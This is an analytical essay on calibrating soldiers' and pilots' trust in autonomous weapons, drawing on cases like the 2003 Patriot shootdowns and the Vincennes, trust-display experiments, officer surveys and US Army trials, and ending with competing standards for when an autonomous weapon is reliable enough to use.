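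Injected failures can give trainees a false idea of how common failures are. Suppose the box that marks the target on the operator's screen flickers in 90% of faulty engagements and 5% of sound ones. If the instructor injects the fault into one run in ten, a flicker means there is a 67% chance of a fault. In service, where the fault occurs once in 200 engagements, the same flicker means only an 8% chance.

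| | Faulty engagements | Chance of a fault when the box flickers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 in 10 | 67% |
| Service | 1 in 200 | 8% |

An operator who has learned only from the exercises will think the drone fails far more often than it does. Instructors should tell trainees the real fault rate and finish with longer exercises in which faults are rare. But even an 8% chance of a fault may justify breaking off the attack if the box might be on a bus, so trainees have to learn how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is.

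Instructors can inject only the faults they know about. For unknown faults, the best they can do is teach trainees to notice conditions that the tests didn't cover, such as a new kind of camouflage or the first snow of the winter.

### Refusing, stopping and retraining

Danks wants a person to make a go/no-go decision before each mission, and trainees have to practise deciding not to launch. If the right answer in every exercise is to launch, they will learn to launch. Some exercises should include both a good reason to keep the drone on the ground, such as a six-hour-old reconnaissance report, and an officer who is impatient to attack. Instructors should judge the decision by what the trainee knew at the time, so a launch into fog should count as a mistake even if the mission succeeds.

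A trainee also needs to know how good he is without the drone's software. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a talk about fighter pilots, uses a definition under which overtrust means that

user's estimate of the machine > user's own success rate > machine's actual success rate

An operator might identify 80% of targets correctly when he pilots a drone by hand, while the software manages 65% in snow. If he thinks the software gets 75% right, he overestimates it but still makes the better choice, which is to do the job himself. If he thinks it gets 85% right, he will hand over to it and do worse. With undertrust, he underestimates software that is more accurate than he is and does the job himself when he should hand over. Instructors can therefore concentrate on the misjudgements that would change a decision. When jamming rules out piloting by hand, his alternative to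 using the software is not to attack, so comparing it with his own skill no longer helps.

If a weapon has a communications link, trainees should rehearse stopping it, including shortly before the point when they no longer can. The Patriot crews of 2003 had time to halt their engagements but had been trained to trust the system.

Operators need retraining when the software changes, even if the update is supposed to make no difference to them. Christianson and his co-authors cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and added software to make it fly like the older model so that pilots would not need extensive retraining. When a faulty sensor gave the software wrong readings, the software repeatedly put the aircraft into dives. Two airliners crashed, the first killing 189 people. The software was not AI, as they acknowledge, but a drone update could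 also add a new way to fail without changing how the drone normally behaves.

They recommend training and evaluating operators continuously, as air forces do with aircrew. If a drone's software changed every two weeks and each change required a day's retraining, each operator would spend 26 days a year retraining. If testers had already compared the old and new versions on recordings, operators could save time by studying only the cases in which the two acted differently.

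### Explanations and confidence displays

Explaining a machine's mistakes can make people trust it more than they should. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, the students distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted. An instructor who tells trainees that a drone missed a lorry because of a shadow may therefore lead them to trust the drone even if it misses lorries constantly.

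Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. If an explanation raised an operator's acceptance of correct nominations from 80% to 90%, and of incorrect ones from 20% to 30%, the operator would trust the software more but be no better at telling the two apart.

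Displays that show a machine's current reliability have better results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), whose experiment Taylor summarises, gave 30 instructor pilots in a simulator a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with updated information estimated the program's accuracy better, so their trust fitted its reliability more closely, and they had fewer stalls caused by ice.

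Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested a warning that appeared only when a person's choices suggested miscalibrated trust. In their online simulation, 116 people used a drone to inspect roads for potholes, choosing between automatic and manual inspection. The reliability of the automatic inspection varied with the weather. Simple cues helped people who overtrusted the drone to correct their reliance. A weapon's operator could use such a cue before launch, but the program producing it would need a good estimate of the weapon's reliability in the current weather.

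Results on confidence are easy to misread because researchers use the word differently. Cancro and colleagues point out that McGuirl and Sarter's measure reflected how closely the current case matched the program's training data. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used "confidence" to mean past performance on similar cases. Cancro and colleagues add that people should disregard a machine's high confidence if the case is probably unlike anything in its training data. A drone's display might therefore need two figures, one for the software's confidence that it has found a tank and one for how closely the image resembles its training images.

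Operators also have to learn to recognise when a display is wrong. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, each in charge of four drones. Their task was to destroy enemy air defences and ignore decoys. A tablet showed a confidence score for each possible target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The scores were accurate for some targets and misleading for others. Participants could check the readings from individual drones, and afterwards received a report on whether they had been right. A task like this would make a good training exercise, because trainees would have to notice when the display was wrong and would soon find out whether they had.

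Scielzo and Lin mainly wanted to test a five-point trust rating that participants could update during the mission, and they report that it was useful for diagnosing trust. Their comparison of heavy and light workloads is less clear, because 7 of 10 scores were accurate in the missions with extra work, compared with 2 of 10 in the others. Any difference between those missions might come from the workload or from the accuracy of the scores.

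In an earlier study, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) used the same rating with 28 people who directed rescue drones after an imaginary tornado. The suggested routes alternated between good and poor every three minutes, without warning. Participants behaved more trustingly when they reported high trust. The two measures of trust therefore agreed, and instructors could use the rating to follow a trainee's trust during an exercise. To find out whether that trust was justified, they would also have to check whether it fell when the routes became poor.

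### Pilots in Air Combat Evolution

The Pentagon has studied pilots' trust in software that flies a fighter in close combat. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* describes a programme of the same name that aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy. When pilots already trust the software too much, calibrating their trust means reducing it, which conflicts with the aim of increasing it.

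The software made fast progress. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a simulated dogfighting tournament in which eight companies entered programs, and which ended in 2020 with the best program beating an expert human pilot. An agent later flew a modified F-16 on several sorties against simulated opponents. These results show what the software can do, but pilots might still trust it too much or too little.

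The company SoarTech led the programme's first phase of work on measuring trust. It modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. SoarTech was also recording how trustworthy the software was. The next step was to be comparing the two and adjusting the pilots' trust to match the software's capabilities.

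In 2022 Taylor, who worked for SoarTech, described an experimental cockpit display. It showed whether the aircraft was in an attacking, neutral or defensive position, estimated its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and warned of hard turns. Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to estimate, and the estimate would be useful only if it was reliable. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow. Taylor warned that calibration sometimes requires telling a pilot to trust the system less, and that a bad display could reduce trust in software that performs well.

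*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment in real aircraft that the programme also partly funded. Pilots performed other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to be flying the aircraft, though the agents' control was simulated. When the pilots used a system that helped them divide their attention between the autopilot and their other work, they performed better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance is a clear benefit, but the extra trust is a benefit only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. Researchers could test this by varying how well the agents fly and checking whether the pilots' trust rises and falls with it.

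## Evidence from weapons crews and soldiers

Air-defence crews have worked beside automated weapons for decades, and official inquiries into some of their worst mistakes describe in detail what crews did in war with weapons they had been trained on. Surveys, experiments and trials cover far more soldiers and measure trust more carefully, but most of those soldiers only answered questionnaires and were in no danger.

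### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system's software classifies each object on its radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. Depending on the mode, it then either recommends an attack to the operator or fires unless somebody stops it.

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. Believing they were under attack, the crew fired and killed both airmen.

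The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had little information that contradicted the software. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false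 alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, but this crew had hardly any other evidence to check. They mainly lacked the knowledge that the label's criteria were very broad and that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles of any kind. With that knowledge, they could have seen how unreliable the label was.

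American pilots soon had reason to distrust the Patriots too. Within days, an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down the US Navy F/A-18 after an operator brought his launchers to "ready" without realising that the battery was in automatic mode. This was a different kind of mistake, because an operator could judge the software's classifications perfectly and still kill someone if he did not know that his own action would authorise it to fire.

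*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because units left the system on its automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view in 2005. It found that the Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles, but that its largely automatic operation did not suit the war in Iraq. Automatic operation made sense under heavy missile attack, when a crew that stopped to question every track would be overwhelmed. But Iraq fired few missiles, and coalition aircraft were constantly overhead. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions.

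The crews' trust might therefore have been about right for the war their instructors had in mind, but it was too high in Iraq because the conditions of use had changed and nobody had retrained the crews.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot in its early years and returned to study the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames designers for automating the system's tasks without thinking enough about the job this left for the operators, who had to watch a screen for hours and then judge the software's decision within moments. He also blames the Army for assuming that an automated system needs less training, although supervising one takes more expertise than pressing buttons in the right order. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

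Hawley's diagnosis fits what the inquiries found, but it is based on very few accidents, and no one has compared these crews with others who received the training he recommends. No one measured how much the crews trusted the Patriot before they fired, either. The inquiries inferred this trust from the crews' training and actions, but a crew that believes a missile is a minute away may fire even if it doubts the system.

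### Aegis crews and the *Vincennes*

Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends American cruisers and destroyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it with the Patriot among weapons that can, under defined conditions, attack without a person triggering each shot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre presents Aegis crews as a better model than Patriot crews. Aegis crews write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for how the system should respond to objects with a certain speed, height and direction. They adapt these rules to the mission and test them, and the captain decides which to activate. The crew can also choose how much the system does by itself, and can use a switch with a physical key to prevent it from firing at all.

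If this account is right, the crew partly understand why the weapon acts, because they wrote some of the rules it follows. That is close to the knowledge Roff and Danks want operators to have. A sailor who wrote a rule to attack anything low, fast and heading for the ship can work out that a friendly jet returning at low level might trigger it.

Scharre's evidence comes largely from visiting crews and talking to the people who train them, so it shows more about how the Navy intends to operate Aegis than about how well the method works under attack. The method has failed at least once, in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

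Requiring an operator's permission before a weapon fires can also endanger the crew. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College thesis by a US Navy commander, describes a fictional scenario in which the destroyer *Nitze* sails past a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. Because the ship is on a peacetime mission, the captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission before it attacks. When supersonic missiles approach, the crew has less than five seconds to respond after the alarm. The ship is lost to the kind of attack Aegis was designed to stop. The scenario illustrates a real difficulty that Montgomery identifies in naval training. The Navy expects sailors to trust human judgement over the machine in peacetime, but their survival in war may depend on trusting the machine instead. Crews in contested waters may not know which situation they are in until they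 are attacked.

The worst accident involving an Aegis ship was mainly due to human error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter diving to attack them, and the captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

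Navy investigators compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing along a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the airport. The investigators thought stress may have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings while the ship was in a gunfight.

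*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. That goes further than the Navy's findings. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's height and transponder code, but the crew had to identify the aircraft from this data, and they misread the data more than they distrusted the system.

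Telling crews to trust their weapon less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to believe the data from its Aegis system. Telling them to trust it more would not have helped the Patriot crew. Both crews would have done better if they had known which outputs were reliable. The Patriot's missile label was unreliable for jets coming in to land, while Aegis's height readings were sound.

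### What officers and cadets say

Surveys can reach more soldiers than accident inquiries, but they record attitudes, often towards weapons the soldiers have never used.

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, almost all aged 18 to 24. Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets whether they would deploy on a combat mission with each of four increasingly independent robots. Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot whose every function a person controlled, compared with 6% for one that a person controlled but that could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. For a robot that made preprogrammed decisions about using force in predefined areas, 51.7% were at least somewhat willing. Only 13.2% were fully willing to serve with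 a fully autonomous robot.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy beside the fully autonomous robot. Their own figures do not support this. The proportion who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. Weighting these by each service's share of the sample gives

0.22 × 41.9% + 0.45 × 48.2% + 0.33 × 50% ≈ 47%

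Just under half were therefore unwilling, and the rest were either willing or unsure.

The word "robot" seems to have influenced some answers. Seven cadets flatly refused to deploy beside a machine that a person would control completely. But the Australian forces already use remote-controlled gun turrets, and Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit that had them. Their attitude may change once they work with such a machine under its ordinary name.

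Over 86% of the cadets rated targeting accuracy as an important concern, and 83% said the same of safety. Loss of human control mattered to 75.5% and accountability to 59.4%. Between 83% and 89% considered it an important benefit if autonomous systems reduced harm to their own side, to allies or to civilians, but fewer than 12% said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants. An army that matched a weapon's priorities to its operators', as the triage researchers did with medics, would have to correct for that indifference, because the law protects enemy soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

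Older officers have also been cautious. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services choose their generals and admirals. He reported the results in *Trust but verify: U.S. troops, artificial intelligence, and an uneasy partnership* (2024). Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced technology in an imaginary war with a major power, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust working with it. The descriptions varied nine attributes at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision and who oversaw it, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each attribute affected trust.

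Officers trusted the technology more when it was not lethal, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more if it protected civilians and friendly troops, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. Trust fell sharply when the technology used lethal force autonomously. Telling officers that China or Russia was adopting similar systems did not make up for a lack of oversight.

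Even careful officers can have clear but mistaken standards for trusting a weapon. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. On a road where few vehicles are military, however, even a drone that classifies 98% of vehicles correctly may attack more civilian vehicles than military ones. Another officer would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers, but the rule of proportionality does not allow a commander to trade lives at a fixed rate.

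Lushenko repeated the experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 American officer cadets at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly if the technology contributed a lot to the mission. This difference matters because junior officers are more likely to work directly with such a weapon, while senior officers decide whether to buy it.

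The war-college officers were a convenience sample, as Lushenko says, and do not represent the American forces. Asking each officer nine times was an efficient way to compare hypothetical technologies, but the more than 800 answers came from only about 100 people. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports very similar findings about AI for strategic decisions, again from officers at these two colleges in October 2023. If this is the same survey, as the dates and places suggest, the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

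Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected, and he counts Roff and Danks's predictability-based trust as another name for this. We can therefore learn little about interpersonal trust from his results. His definition also combines an attitude with a decision. There is reason to separate the two, because Lushenko (2023) argues in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can support the use of technologies they don't trust, which he calls a serious problem.

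An officer can approve a drone without expecting it to act well. He may approve it because the enemy has something similar, because he has run out of artillery shells, or because his superiors have already decided. The soldiers beside the drone may then take his approval as a sign that he trusts it, when he has only judged it better than having no drone. An army that wants to know whether its officers trust a weapon has to ask them about trust and approval separately.

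### How people respond to a machine's advice

Experiments can go further than surveys by measuring whether people rely on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified pictured aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

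In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The experimenters also varied at random whether the advice was right. Sometimes the adviser was unreachable, and the first answer stood.

People changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Their willingness to change an answer on an AI's advice rose with experience, knowledge and familiarity with AI, then fell among those who knew most. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and was 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as people learning just enough about AI to become overconfident in it, then learning its limits.

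The curve alone doesn't show automation bias, because it counts every changed answer, including those the AI rightly corrected. Someone who changes 16% of answers may be ignoring good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. In a separate analysis, people who had done badly in practice made better use of the AI if they knew more about it, with their share of correct answers rising from just over 50% to nearly 70%. This is better evidence, but it covers only those participants.

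People's confidence in their own skill also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers on the AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This makes sense because someone who can recognise the aircraft needs less help. On average, participants identified slightly more than half the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers.

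Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who would do this job. But soldiers may respond differently, because they have practised such tasks and expect to answer for their mistakes.

The largest experiment with soldiers, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the soldiers showed strong aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

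This aversion is evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But it is a mistake only if the machine's advice is at least as good as the alternative, and asking for more evidence is often right when many civilians are at risk. Reducing it is an improvement only if soldiers accept more of the good recommendations without also accepting more of the bad ones. In laboratory studies, explaining a machine's recommendations has often led people to accept more of both.

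Soldiers in an experiment may also be more careful than soldiers in a war. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that the paper cites reports of Israeli operators approving targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, an operator's attitude to the algorithm may have mattered less than the threshold he was told to apply. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also distinguishes between how such systems influence people's responses to a recommendation and how they increase the scale and speed of attacks. A soldier who rejects doubtful targets in a short experiment might not keep doing so if the system produced hundreds a day and his commander wanted them dealt with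 by evening.

### Whether soldiers' reliance tracks reliability

Researchers have to compare how soldiers respond to good and bad advice from a machine to find out whether they rely on it at the right times. Kahn and colleagues tried this in May 2025 by repeating the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

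| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and beliefs about it. This is the most direct evidence so far that some future officers resist bad advice from a machine better than civilians do. It also casts doubt on the earlier assumption that the public can stand in for military personnel in this task.

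The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept correct advice. But the number of trials suggests that many of these people simply agreed with the AI. The cadets made 2,360 identifications, half of them from the easier pictures, and an AI advised them about 44% of the time:

2,360 × 0.5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

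That is almost exactly the 516 trials in the table, so the table seems to include trials in which the AI gave the same answer as the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept his own would then count as averse to the algorithm. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so most of the 229 cases may be of this kind. The public's figures have the same problem. The figure for following wrong advice is less affected, because a participant had to change his answer to be counted.

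Ignoring the AI was also a good policy in this experiment. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, so it was no better than a coin toss. Participants didn't know this, but anyone who could identify the aircraft better than chance did best by never changing an answer. An experiment in which the AI was right nine times out of ten would have been a fairer test of whether cadets refuse help they need.

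Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. The young civilians changed nearly the same share in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets therefore calibrated their reliance to what they had been told about the adviser's reliability, not to any actual difference, since both advisers were wrong equally often. In service, a habit of believing test reports is useful if the reports are honest and cover the conditions at the front, but otherwise it may do harm.

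Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. West Point selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small bonus in their course marks. The cadets also worked with still pictures and an adviser, and never had to decide whether to launch a weapon that would choose its own targets.

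### The US Army's trials with armed drones and robots

The US Army has tried to study trust in armed machines while soldiers are using them. In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, its purpose is to develop standards, methods and evidence to show whether AI is reliable before troops receive it. At the time there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI. The centre assigned the study of armed systems to an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey.

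*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes the laboratory's work with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the drones and armed four-legged robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Live demonstrations | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched them drop live munitions and heard explanations of their failures |
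| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in simulated missions |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained with new systems, then fought mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or fired a gun mounted on a four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

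Few studies of trust have come as close to soldiers' ordinary work as this one. The researchers lived alongside one unit for a month, from before its training until after the mock battles. They fitted commanders and operators with recorders and cameras, and filmed them planning missions, carrying them out and discussing the results. They then built the virtual environment with the same kinds of terrain and equipment, and included difficulties and errors they had seen in the earlier events.

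They also wrote their own questionnaire, because they thought the general scales missed what matters in battle. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, they asked people to compare the machine with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier pairs up with. Questions covered whether the machine would stay concealed, avoid killing its own side, give proper covering fire, guard a flank and carry out an order to kill without constant supervision. These questions make Roff and Danks's comparison with a comrade more concrete than any of the surveys did.

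The questionnaire did not work as the researchers had hoped. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If all the questions measure trust, the groups should correspond to recognisable parts of it. Three groups made some sense, covering whether the machine worked and followed the plan, whether it was negligent or dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth group contained positive questions about trust, but they pointed in the negative direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. For example, a soldier asked whether a drone is "accurate and safe" has no good answer if he thinks it is accurate but not safe.

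The sample may also have been too small. The factor analysis used answers from 67 soldiers in total, across the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering exercise. With so few people, the groups of questions can change noticeably if a handful of soldiers answer differently. The soldiers had also used different machines, so a question about danger may have meant one thing to a drone operator and another to someone walking beside an armed robot.

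Two of the events could still provide better evidence than a single questionnaire. In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Their ratings could show whether trust changes as a unit gets to know a weapon, as Roff and Danks propose. To learn whether it changed for good reasons, the researchers would have to compare each rating with the drone's performance up to then. In the virtual environment, they measured trust, performance and reliance, and looked at how trust varied with the weapon's level of autonomy.

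The live-fire event had the most suitable design for testing calibration. The researchers put the 18 drone operators into three groups, and the system succeeded more often for some groups than for others. If trust was calibrated, the groups that saw more successes should have trusted the system more. However, if the groups were equal in size, each had only six soldiers. Two groups of that size would need to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is nearly two points.

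The event ended early because all three drones broke. The armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point about soldiers' trust. Soldiers would certainly have been right to doubt that the drones would survive a campaign. But the drones had been dropping training rounds on stationary targets, so the breakdowns gave soldiers no reason to change their minds about whether an autonomous drone would choose the right target.

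When Mezzacappa and colleagues published in 2025, they were still analysing the recordings and questionnaires and had not reported whether soldiers' trust rose and fell with the machines' performance. Comparing trust with performance over time would give the most useful result. If a soldier's trust in a drone's flying fell after the crashes while his trust in its target recognition stayed the same, that would suggest calibrated trust. Researchers could not detect this difference with a questionnaire that measured only trust in the drone as a whole.

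## How much trust is enough to use an autonomous weapon

Suppose that the Army's researchers get the result they hoped for, and a platoon's trust in its drone matches the drone's performance. The soldiers expect 92% of its attacks to hit valid targets, and 92% of them do. Somebody still has to decide whether 92% is good enough to launch it. Writers on the subject defend four different standards:

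- The weapon performs at least as well as a competent soldier would.
- It performs well enough for the commander to meet his legal duties in this particular attack.
- Its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.
- No performance is enough, because people should not delegate killing to a machine.

A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another, so people who agree on how a drone performs may still disagree about whether to use it.

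### As good as a competent soldier

Pfaff (2020), who teaches ethics at the US Army War College, argues in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* that weapons nobody can stop should be allowed only where commanders can trust them to perform at least as well as human soldiers. For other weapons, he wants operators either to authorise every harmful action or to watch closely enough to prevent violations. He also thinks commanders and operators should know how a machine works, so that they can tell how it will interpret their instructions. Roff and Danks hope training will achieve much of this.

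The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that machines could pass this test, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is armed may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the man's intentions are clear. It feels no fear and no anger over dead friends, and its sensors may be better than human senses. Arkin also thought machines would avoid the mistake people make under stress of fitting new information to what they already expect, as the crew of the *Vincennes* apparently did.

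Arkin would accept imperfect machines if they behaved better than soldiers, whose record is poor. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", separate software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block unlawful ones. He expected this to work only in narrow settings and has supported a moratorium until machines meet his standard.

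Ramos (2026) defends human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, but he concedes that good soldiers make terrible mistakes. He begins with his Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight and tired in a way a machine would not have been.

Arkin's point about self-preservation is convincing for a ground robot but weaker for a loitering munition, which has to find a target before its battery runs out and cannot wait for a suspect to shoot first.

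Machines may also lack the background knowledge that makes restraint possible. Pfaff imagines soldiers who burst into a room and see children running at them with knives. If the soldiers know that the village is Sikh, that Sikhs often wear a ceremonial dagger, and what children look like when they play, they will not shoot. A programmer would have to anticipate all of this or find a way for the machine to learn it. Pfaff also describes software that some units in Iraq used to choose safe routes for convoys. It once recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was so dangerous, so the software had no recent attacks on record there and rated it among the safer routes.

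Emotions also restrain soldiers. Pity or disgust has stopped some from carrying out criminal orders, and a machine that lacks anger also lacks pity. The ethical governor might block such orders, but not if the people giving them also wrote its rules.

A larger weakness is that Arkin compares real soldiers with machines that engineers hope to build. A fair test would give both the same mission in the same place, and count the valid targets they missed as well as the people they wrongly attacked. Even a machine that did better on this test could do more harm in total, because armies would use it more often. If soldiers make 100 attacks a month and choose the wrong target in 3% of them, they make three wrongful attacks. If drones are wrong only 2% of the time but are cheap enough for 1,000 attacks a month, they make twenty.

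### Good enough for this attack

Under the law, a commander has to meet his three duties in each attack, regardless of how well the average soldier would have done. Using a drone that identifies only 65% of targets correctly in snow might be lawful on a stretch of front where reconnaissance has found only tanks, wrecks and decoys, since its mistakes would waste munitions without killing civilians. In a village, using a drone that outperforms most soldiers might be unlawful if the commander also has a piloted drone whose operator could wait for the street to empty.

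American policy is closer to this standard than to the other three. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), sets no minimum accuracy and, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, prohibits no particular weapon.

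The main rule on human control in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. For a ship's gun, the appropriate judgment may be the captain's decision to switch it to automatic. The wording fits very different weapons, but two officers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same drone complies.

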